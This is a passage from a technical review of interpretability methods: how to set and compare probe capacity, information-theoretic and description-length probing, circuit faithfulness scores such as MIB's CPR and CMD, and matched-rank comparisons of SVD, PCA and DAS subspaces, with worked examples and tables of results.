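to predict how many steps separate words i and j in the grammatical tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the inner products behind this distance with a *kernel*, a nonlinear measure of similarity. The matrix B keeps its size, so the parameter count stays the same. They tested six languages, and one kernel, the radial basis function, beat the original probe in all of them.

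With this kernel, the squared distance becomes 2 − 2exp(−D/2σ²), where σ is a fixed width. It rises with D and levels off at 2, so for a given B it ranks all pairs of words in the same order as the original probe. A tree built by joining the closest words first depends only on that order. The two probes can therefore produce the same set of trees, which is a much closer match than having 10,690 weights each. If the kernel version recovers better trees, it is because training with the new distance led to a different B. Other kernels can change the order of the pairs, and for those an equal parameter count is again weak evidence of equal capacity.

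### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that control tasks reward pure memorizers. A control task gives each word a single tag, whereas in real tagging a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore a lookup table that stores the tag of every training word and guesses the most common tag for any other word. Such a table has no learned parameters, so a high control score doesn't necessarily mean that a probe is complex in any general sense.

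For tagging, the objection is weaker than it looks, because memorizing words could also inflate the score on the real task. But a probe can also learn to combine features, and a word-type control doesn't measure that. Hewitt and Liang found a possible example when they compared the errors of ten linear and ten nonlinear taggers. The nonlinear ones often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the nonlinear probe detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

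The control has to suit the task. If the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, there are only two word types, and nearly any probe could memorize a label for each. A more useful control might assign a random label to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of the last ten digits.

A second objection is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results confirm this. They trained the same probes on both contextual layers of ELMo and on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word embeddings. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives these control accuracies for tagging:

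| Representation | Linear | One hidden layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 75.7 | 95.5 | 19.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 71.2 | 92.8 | 21.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | 65.2 | 88.2 | 23.0 |

The linear probe's control accuracy varies by more than 10 points although its capacity is constant. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being harder to read from the second layer. Control accuracy therefore can't serve as a fixed rating of a probe. This matters less when comparing two probes on one representation, because both read the same activations. Their control accuracies differ by about 20 to 23 points in all three rows. Settings matched on one layer may not match on another, so a researcher should repeat the matching for each layer.

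Some researchers reject the premise and argue for using the most powerful probe available, a view that the next section takes up.

### Reporting differences cell by cell

Matching matters most when the nonlinear probe performs better. If a well-trained nonlinear probe with more capacity does no better than a linear one, the linear probe is sufficient, and reducing the nonlinear probe's capacity wouldn't change that. Several papers from 2026 use nonlinear probes to check linear results in this way. Their findings are easiest to interpret when they give the difference between the two probes for each *cell* (a combination of model, task and, where relevant, layer).

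Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks on formal tasks and probed them for the correct running answer. One task was parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. Another was Dyck-2, which asks how deeply brackets of two types are nested. The nonlinear probe had 256 hidden units, and each accuracy is an average over four training runs:

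| Task | Network | Layer | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba | 3 | 99.79 | 99.96 |
| Parity | Transformer | 3 | 99.93 | 99.95 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 1 | 99.94 | 100.00 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 0 | 99.21 | 99.96 |

In these cells, a nonlinear probe could improve on the linear one by less than one point. At layer 0 of the Mamba network on Dyck-2, by contrast, the nonlinear probe led by 6.05 points. Jiang takes this as a sign that the encoding is partly nonlinear at that layer and that later layers make it linear. But the larger nonlinear probe might also be computing part of the nesting depth itself. A control task at that layer would help decide between the two explanations.

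*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also contains an exception that an average could have hidden. The study tested whether probes could recover properties such as trend slope or oscillation frequency from nine networks that forecast time series. A probe's score is its correlation with the true value divided by the correlation that a well-informed statistical estimator achieves, so 1 means the probe does as well as the estimator. For oscillation, the nine linear probes have a median score of 0.69, and nonlinear probes raised the median by only 0.046. For trend slope, the linear probe scores about 1.00 on eight networks but 0.37 on the ninth, TimesFM 3. A nonlinear probe didn't recover the missing trend information there either, which is evidence against the linear probe being too weak, although a different nonlinear probe might still succeed.

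Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, had a similar reason to try stronger probes. Their linear probes estimated the central air pressure of tropical cyclones from a vision model's activations, and did worse on intense storms than on moderate ones. They then trained two nonlinear probes on DINOv3-base, the model with the best linear results. An error of 1.0 is what one would get by always guessing the mean:

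| Probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |

The extra capacity didn't remove the problem. The transformer did better than the other probe on moderate storms but worse on intense ones, so an overall average would have hidden where each probe failed.

### Testing whether the difference is real

Small differences between linear and nonlinear probes should be tested for statistical significance. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compares four probes that detect visual concepts in image representations. Two are linear (a support vector machine and logistic regression), and two are nonlinear (a support vector machine with a radial basis kernel and TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data). It scores each probe by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores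 higher than a random image without it. For the vision model DINOv2, all four probes reached an AUC of 0.88 on face photographs and 0.91 on skin lesions, with no statistically significant difference between the linear and nonlinear probes.

Two probes may not be equally good even if a test finds no significant difference between them, because the difference may be too small for that test to detect. A *paired* test can detect much smaller differences than an unpaired one. It computes the difference between the two probes for each concept, on the same test images, and then checks whether those differences are consistently above or below zero.

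Suppose a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by 0.01 on each of the 39 face concepts. The averages would differ by 0.01, well within the ±0.03 that Zaigrajew and colleagues give for each average, because that margin reflects how much the concepts differ in difficulty. But if each probe were equally likely to win on any concept, and the concepts were independent, the chance of either probe winning all 39 would be about 4 × 10⁻¹². The skin-lesion data has only four concepts, so the chance is 12.5%, and counting wins could never reach the usual 5% threshold. Concepts labeled on the same images also aren't fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests.

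If the nonlinear probe does significantly better than the linear one, the researcher should still compare the two on a control task with random labels in the same cell. A nonlinear probe that gains 5 points over the linear probe on the real task and none on the control task is much better evidence of a nonlinear encoding than one that gains 5 points on both. The control probes should have the same architecture, number of training examples and tuning budget as the probes for the real task. If a researcher tries ten values of weight decay on the real labels but only one on the random labels, control accuracy may be too low and selectivity too high.

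### Choosing a family of nonlinear probes

Control accuracy helps to set a probe's size but not to choose which kind of nonlinear probe to use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes choosing by symmetry. It proves that if two networks give identical output scores on every input, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible *affine map*, h′ = Ah + b, provided the activations and output weights span the whole space. The choice of coordinates is therefore partly arbitrary, and a family of probes shouldn't be able to read a property in one set of coordinates but not in another.

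A family of probes that allows squares of coordinates but no products can change when the axes are rotated. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns x₁² into ½x₁² + x₁x₂ + ½x₂², which contains a product, so the rotated probe falls outside the family. Allowing all squares and products keeps rotated probes inside it. Lee and Kondor's general result concerns families that form a finite-dimensional linear space, in which any weighted sum of two probes is also in the family. Apart from the family containing only the zero function, the only such families unchanged by every affine change of coordinates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and quadratic probes are degree 2.

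The theorem doesn't rule out the usual probes with a hidden layer, because adding two of them generally gives a probe with twice as many hidden units. These probes can also absorb any affine change of coordinates if their first layer is trainable and has biases. The symmetry argument is exact only for the final layer, and even there, training can break the symmetry, because weight decay penalizes large weights and rescaling a coordinate changes how large its weight needs to be.

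Symmetry does not equalize capacity either. On a 768-dimensional activation, a linear probe with one output has 769 coefficients and a full quadratic probe has 296,065. Lee and Kondor therefore also use a restricted quadratic probe with about three times as many parameters as the linear probe. It multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear term. On a task about agreement between tokens, it raised AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

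A quadratic probe is well suited to predicting agreement. If x and y are each +1 or −1, their product is +1 exactly when they match, whereas no weighted sum of x and y separates matches from mismatches. A quadratic probe could therefore compute agreement itself from two linearly encoded values. The gain shows that a degree-2 function of the activations predicts agreement much better than a linear one, but not whether the network had already made the comparison. A suitable control would encode two unrelated binary features in the same activations and use the probe to predict whether they match. If the quadratic probe gained as much there, its gain on agreement would not be evidence that the network computes agreement.

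## Should probe capacity be limited at all?

Limiting a probe's capacity makes sense only if a more powerful probe could give misleading results. In their 2020 paper criticizing control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues argue that it can't, and that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can train.

### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Suppose the purpose of probing is to find out how much information an activation R carries about a label T. The natural quantity to estimate is then the *mutual information*:

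I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the label's entropy, or how uncertain one is about the label before seeing the activation. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p of each label given each activation. A probe supplies estimated probabilities q instead. Its expected loss on new data, the average of −log₂ q for the correct label, equals

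H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The second term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe brings this bound closer to the true value, so deliberately weakening the probe only loosens it. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that encodes the property.

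The argument avoids the problem of fitting random training labels, because it concerns the loss on new data. It also changes how to interpret control tasks. When every word has one random tag and the activation identifies the word, the activation carries information about the tag, and a high probe score correctly indicates this.

The trouble comes from the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that no function of a variable can carry more information about T than the variable itself. BERT's activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certain with continuous vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so both carry the same amount of information. The same is true of any layer that keeps sentences distinct,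 even in an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and call the search for syntax in such activations nonsensical under their definition, since the answer is known before anyone trains a probe.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, but they randomize nothing in the labels. A *control function* c replaces each activation with something poorer, such as a fixed vector for the word that stays the same in every sentence. The *gain* is the information lost in this replacement:

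G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

A fixed vector for "love" can't distinguish the noun from the verb, so the gain measures what the sentence adds to the word.

To estimate each entropy, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multilayer probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They did this in eleven languages for multilingual BERT and for fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. The English part-of-speech labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages. The largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the label entropy.

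For parts of speech, however, the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain can't be negative, because the fastText vector is a function of the activation. The estimate subtracts one imperfect probe's loss from another's, so it can be too high or too low. In these six languages, the best of 50 powerful probes did not estimate mutual information accurately enough to get the sign of the gain right. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

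Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, locate the difficulty by rearranging the same formula:

probe loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q).

Two representations can carry the same mutual information and still give different losses, because the probe gets closer to the true probabilities with one than with the other. Zhu and Rudzicz also prove that selectivity and gain have errors of almost the same form if both use this loss. In their experiments with more than 10,000 combinations of probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because measuring the same criterion by accuracy and by loss gives correlations that are just as low. But with correlations this small, the two criteria would often select different probes.

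### What a bounded reader can use

An encrypted message carries as much mutual information about its topic as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any real reader, the plain text is far more useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, capture this difference by restricting the reader to a family V of predictors. They define *V-information* as

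I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R),

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve from R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve without R. If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the target.

Mutual information and linear V-information differ in the agreement task from the previous section, where the label indicates whether x and y match. If x and y are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the pair carries 1 bit of mutual information about the label, but the linear V-information is 0. If the next layer computes the product xy and stores it as a third coordinate, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linear V-information rises to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational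 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction between total and usable information for labels with a highly nonlinear encoding.

Restricting the probe family also makes V-information easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between V-information measured on a sample and its true value. The bound grows with the family's ability to fit random noise and shrinks as the number of examples increases. Estimation is hardest with an unlimited probe, which is consistent with the negative gains for BERT.

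In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply to Pimentel and colleagues that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. A linear probe, for instance, tests whether the encoding is linear. The limit on capacity is then part of the hypothesis, and a more powerful probe would test a different one.

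Whether to limit a probe's capacity depends largely on the claim being tested. The strongest available probe is the right one for testing whether activations contain any trace of a property, such as private data that an attacker might extract. Comparing how well two layers or networks represent the property requires probes with the same capacity limit, because unlimited probes would score equally on all invertible representations of the same input.

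Subtracting a baseline can also mislead when the probe is limited, because a representation may have made some of the baseline's information harder to read. *Conditional probing* avoids this by giving both probes the baseline B. One probe also receives the activation, the other receives a vector of zeros, and the result is the difference in their performance. Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo with linear probes, using the word embedding as B. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent difference between the layers came from word identity being harder to read in the second layer, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected.

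### Letting the network choose the limit

Two years after arguing for bigger probes, several of the researchers had changed position. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) write that probing only makes sense with some constraint on complexity. They take that constraint from the network, giving the probe exactly the same form as the component that reads the activation.

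They tested this on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. The probe was a new attention head of the same size as the network's own, trained to predict each word's grammatical parent. They estimated that an English sentence carries 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, and the probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT's seventh layer. A more restricted version, which forces the head to treat both words in a pair the same way, extracted only 23 bits. A probe more limited than the network's own heads can therefore understate what the network can access.

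This principle removes an arbitrary choice, but it measures what a component could extract if retrained. None of BERT's original attention heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees. The 31.2 bits are also an estimate from a larger neural network, so if that network missed some information, the true share would be lower than the reported 90%. The principle also doesn't provide a limit for comparing networks whose components differ.

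### Comparing at every complexity

A researcher can also train probes at many capacities and compare the curves of accuracy against capacity, instead of choosing one capacity. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra et al., 2020) calls a probe *Pareto optimal* if no competing probe is both simpler and more accurate, and all such probes make up the *Pareto frontier*. The paper summarizes the frontier by its *Pareto hypervolume*, which in two dimensions is the area under the frontier over a fixed range of complexity.

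For example, put complexity on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that three probes have these scores:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.75 |

C is off the frontier because B is simpler and more accurate. A gives the best accuracy available between complexities of 0.2 and 0.5, and B gives the best from 0.5 upward. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.58.

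*Pareto Probing* measures complexity in several ways:

- **Rank:** the number of nonzero singular values of the weight matrix W in a linear probe.
- **Nuclear norm:** the sum of those singular values. Training adds this sum, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss, and a larger λ gives a simpler probe.
- **Shuffled labels:** the accuracy that a probe of the same design reaches on its own training data after a random reordering of the labels.

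The shuffled-label measure is an experimental counterpart to Cover's count of labelings, and it works for any architecture. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, it shuffles labels between individual tokens. The same word can therefore have different labels in different places, so the probe can't succeed just by memorizing one label per word.

Very simple probes, as measured by the nuclear norm, did worse with BERT than with a *one-hot* code, which represents each word by an arbitrary vector of its own and ignores the rest of the sentence, on part-of-speech labels in all five languages tested. This is probably because a word's identity is often enough to predict its tag, and a one-hot code makes that identity as easy to read as possible. Looking up each word's most common tag in the training data gives 86% accuracy in English. Selecting representations only by how well the simplest probe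 does would thus favor a code that contains no context.

However, part of the one-hot code's advantage may be an artifact. The researchers trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe but kept BERT's activations fixed. The nuclear norm measures only W, so it misses anything learned in those vectors.

The choice of complexity measure can also change the ranking. These are hypervolumes for part-of-speech labels:

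| Language | Nuclear norm: BERT | fastText | Rank: BERT | fastText | Shuffled labels: BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

BERT leads in English on every measure. In Finnish, fastText leads by nuclear norm and BERT by rank, although both results come from linear probes on the same data. In Marathi, BERT leads on both of these measures but falls behind with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label results include probes with up to five hidden layers, so this last comparison changes the kind of probe as well as the measure.

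A harder task separated the representations more clearly. When the probe had to recover the whole dependency tree, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57 and fastText's was 0.40, using shuffled labels. The difference had been only 0.04 on parts of speech. Marathi was again an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

### Counting bits instead of limiting the probe

*Minimum description length* combines accuracy and complexity in a single unit. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible.

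If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives a label probability q, an efficient code can send that label in about −log₂ q bits. A certain prediction costs nothing, and a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe yet, and sending the weights would also cost bits. The *online code* gets around this as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no probe. With K possible labels, this costs t₁ log₂ K bits.
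2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, with the same random seed, so they end up with identical weights.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block of labels.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(labels in block i+1),

where q_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Each label costs bits according to how well a probe predicts it before seeing it, so memorizing a label after it has arrived brings no benefit.

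As a small example, take 16 different words with two possible tags. Suppose that the real tags follow a simple pattern and the random ones are much harder to learn. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct tag:

| Words sent | Labels already known | Real tags: probability | Bits | Random tags: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
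| 3–4 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | 4.2 | | 12.1 |

The 0.70 in the last row reflects an assumed accidental regularity in the random tags. Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 16 bits. After training on all 16 words, a large probe might fit both sets of tags perfectly, but the code for the random tags is nearly three times as long as the code for the other set.

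Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design that had low selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's study.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Control | Online code, kilobits: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
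| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the control task than on real tagging, yet the control labels took 75% more bits to encode. Control accuracy should be higher here, because a word embedding fully determines the control label but not the part of speech of an ambiguous word. Voita and Titov are therefore too harsh when they say that accuracy gives the wrong result for this layer. Code length also includes the bits needed to learn thousands of unrelated word–tag pairs.

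The result held for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on this layer, whereas accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them. The two contextual layers also kept the same order by code length across five random seeds, while their order by accuracy changed from seed to seed.

A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to send the weights. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over weights, and Alice uses more bits for weights that she has to specify precisely. This code gave similar lengths, and training with it also pruned the probe, so the final size didn't have to be set by hand. On the first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control tags.

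*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates the structured part of a description from the random part. It defines the structured part, *epiplexity*, as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data under a limit on computation. Epiplexity counts any structure that a bounded observer can extract, whether or not it matters for a particular task, so it can't replace probing for a chosen property.

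### Choices that remain in a code length

Using description length still requires a choice of capacity. Hewitt and colleagues note that Alice and Bob still have to agree on a family of probes. The variational code also needs a prior, and *Pareto Probing* warns that one can "hack" the prior to favor certain probes. The stability that Voita and Titov found across ten designs is reassuring, but all ten were ordinary networks with one or two hidden layers, trained in the same way.

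The amount of data can also affect how representations rank. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that the online code length is the area under the curve of loss against training-set size, up to the size of the dataset. Adding data extends this area and can reverse the ranking of two representations.

In their example, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of d input bits. One representation is the label itself with some random errors, and the other is the raw input. Suppose d is 100 and 10% of the noisy labels are wrong. Encoding each true label given its noisy version then takes about 0.47 bits, no matter how many examples there are. A learner that reads the raw input and solves for the hidden subset needs one bit for each label it can't work out from earlier examples, up to a total of 100 bits. With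 100 examples, the noisy labels give the shorter code, at about 47 bits compared with nearly 100. With 1,000 examples, the raw input gives the shorter code, at 100 bits compared with about 469. The ranking changes at roughly 213 examples.

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. One of their measures is the number of examples a probe needs to reach ε. The other, *surplus description length*, adds up only the loss above ε. Neither depends on how much data the researcher collected, provided there is enough to reach ε. But the researcher has to choose ε, and the result still depends on the learning algorithm.

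### Scoring circuits over many sizes

The same approach works for methods that don't train probes. A *circuit* is a set of network components and connections meant to account for the network's behavior on a task. Larger circuits usually reproduce more of the behavior, so comparing circuits of different sizes raises the same problem as comparing probes of different capacities.

The MIB benchmark from Mueller and colleagues includes a track for methods that find circuits. To test a circuit C, it replaces the activity of everything outside C with activity from a counterfactual input. It then measures m, the difference between the network's scores for two competing answers. *Faithfulness* is

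f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the empty circuit. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the network.

Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's connections. With k as the share of connections, MIB computes two scores:

- CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
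- CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

CPR rewards circuits that outperform the whole network, whereas CMD penalizes any departure from it. Mueller and colleagues also convert circuits made of neurons or whole components into an equivalent number of connections. A component counts as all its outgoing connections, and each of its d neurons counts as 1/d of them.

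On a task where GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. A gradient-based method that selects individual connections scored 0.03, and a version that selects whole components scored 0.27. Mueller and colleagues attribute the component version's weaker result to the many connections that come with each component. The conversion therefore affects the ranking, much as the complexity measure does in Pareto probing.

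*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a community competition built on MIB, so the way MIB combines sizes affects more than one paper's results. Using ten sizes prevents a researcher from picking the one that suits a method best, but the sizes don't count equally. MIB joins neighboring points with straight lines and measures the area under them on a linear scale of circuit size. As a result, the 50% circuit gets 40% of the total weight, the 20% circuit gets 20%, and the seven sizes up to 10% share 15%. The remaining 25% goes to the full network, where faithfulness is 1 for every method.

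*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) criticizes this weighting because nearly every method has already recovered the behavior at large sizes. It gives an example from a Qwen model in which CPR and CMD both prefer a curve that rises late and overshoots 1 to a curve that rises early. A simpler case shows how this can happen even without overshooting:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at 0.1% to 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
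| Faithfulness at 1% and 2% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Faithfulness at 5% to 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CPR (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Average on a logarithmic size scale | 0.65 | 0.50 |

B does better on both MIB scores, even though A recovers 90% of the behavior with 1% of the connections and B recovers none of it at that size. Averaging over a logarithmic scale, as *Slaying the Hydra* does, puts A ahead. A is the better choice for finding a circuit small enough to study by hand, but B is better when an exact match is necessary and a circuit with 5% of the connections is acceptable.

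Changing the scale doesn't solve the problem when curves cross. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits in a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one on the same kind of sentence-completion task. The normal model has the larger net area because it leads at roughly 64 to 512 connections. The two models reach 85% faithfulness with the same number of connections, but the adversarially trained one needs substantially fewer to reach 90% or 95%. The paper doesn't count anything below 85% as a working circuit, so by its standard the range where the normal model leads shouldn't decide the comparison. Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own threshold, and *Pareto Probing* recommends against reporting a hypervolume without its frontier.

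## How should SVD or PCA be compared with DAS at the same number of dimensions?

Like a circuit, a subspace has a size, its rank k. The same interchange formula works for subspaces from SVD, PCA and DAS, so they are easy to compare at equal k. Matching k prevents one method from scoring higher just because it copies more of the source activation. However, SVD still ranks directions by variance, while DAS chooses them for their effect on the output.

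A few directions often account for much of the variance in a language model's activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 principal components explained 40% to 90% of the variance in activations with about 5,000 dimensions. These components don't necessarily control the output. Barez and colleagues point out that much of the information researchers care about depends on context or on the region of activation space, so variance alone can't capture it.

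*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compares a PCA subspace with a supervised one of the same size. Its test classifies activations by their nearest neighbors and scores the result by AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Full activation | PCA, k = 10 | Supervised, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.909 |
| Second | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.661 |
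| Third | 0.574 | 0.537 | 0.709 |

PCA did no better than the full activation at any of six sizes from 1 to 50. The test didn't intervene on the activations, so it can't show which directions the models use. It also can't show what caused the gap between PCA and the supervised subspace, because the supervised subspace was fitted using labels and could also combine directions in ways that PCA doesn't.

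### Five subspaces of the same rank

A researcher can separate these causes by running intermediate methods between SVD and DAS, all at the same k. Let V_m be the matrix whose columns are the first m principal components, with m somewhere between k and d. The five subspaces are:

1. **Random subspace:** k directions drawn at random.
2. **Top-k SVD:** the first k components.
3. **Selected components:** k of the first m components, chosen for their effect on the output when swapped on the training pairs.
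4. **Restricted DAS:** the span of P = V_m Q, where Q is a trained m × k matrix with orthonormal columns.
5. **Full DAS:** the span of a trained d × k matrix P.

In restricted DAS, P also has orthonormal columns, so the interchange formula doesn't change. Training adjusts Q and keeps V_m fixed. If m = k, the only available subspace is the top-k SVD subspace, and if m = d, restricted DAS becomes full DAS.

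Each gap between neighbors on this ladder has its own interpretation:

| Gap at fixed k | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random subspace to top-k SVD | how much it helps to follow variance |
| Top-k SVD to selected components | whether labels find useful components further down the variance order |
| Selected components to restricted DAS | whether the useful directions are mixtures of components |
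| Restricted DAS to full DAS | whether directions outside the first m components help |

The four-dimensional example from the start of the report shows how this works. The network answers "yes" if the second and third coordinates add up to more than a threshold. Suppose that the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, that the first has ten times the standard deviation of the others, and that the variances of the other three fall very slightly from the second to the fourth. The principal components are then the coordinates themselves, in order. If the threshold is the average sum, the base and source are random inputs, and the hypothesis predicts the source's answer, the IIA at k = 1 is:

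| Subspace | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | just over 50% | just over 50% |
| Top-k SVD | 50% | 50% |
| Selected components | 67% | 67% |
| Restricted DAS | 67% | 100% |
| Full DAS | 100% | 100% |

Top-k SVD swaps the first coordinate, which has no effect. Selection picks the second coordinate. Swapping it produces a sum that shares one of its two terms with the source's sum, so the two sums have a correlation of 0.5. Two normal variables with that correlation fall on the same side of their averages two-thirds of the time. The direction (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 transfers the whole sum, but selection can't pick it because it mixes two components.

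The last 33 points count as a gain from mixing components when m = 3, but as a gain from directions outside the first two components when m = 2. Because the explanation depends on m, a researcher should report results for more than one value. The comparison also depends on k. With k = 2 and m = 3, selection can take both relevant coordinates and reach 100%, so DAS has no advantage.

Barez and colleagues also criticize PCA for forcing its directions into right angles when the underlying features may overlap. For swaps, this constraint matters only when selecting individual components, because any subspace has an orthonormal basis, and DAS uses one as well.

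### Training scores and test scores on the ladder

In the sequence top-k SVD, selection, restricted DAS and full DAS, each method will match or beat the one before it on training loss if its search is perfect, provided that the searches use the same loss and that selection and restricted DAS use the same m. If full DAS has a higher training loss than restricted DAS, its search missed a better subspace that was available to it, and the researcher should try other learning rates or restarts.

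There is no such guarantee on new pairs, because the freedom to fit the training pairs also grows. With d = 4,096, k = 16 and m = 256, top-k SVD gives one subspace, while selection chooses among about 2⁸³. Restricted DAS has k(m − k) = 3,840 degrees of freedom, and full DAS has 65,280. If full DAS beats restricted DAS on the training pairs but not on new ones, it has probably overfit the training pairs.

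Even on new pairs, a gain for full DAS may not mean that it found a subspace the network uses. The effect of a swap depends both on how far the activation moves along a direction and on how sensitive the output is to that direction. DAS can combine a direction along which the activation moves a lot with a different one to which the output is sensitive, even if the network never connects the two. Restricting DAS to the first m components makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

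*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies SVD to 500 stored activations and learns which singular vectors to keep. It trains a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each vector, so that swapping the chosen vectors would produce the outputs its causal model predicts, and then rounds the mask to zeros and ones. A penalty in the loss controls how many vectors are kept. To match DAS at a given k, one could adjust this penalty or keep the k vectors with the highest mask values.

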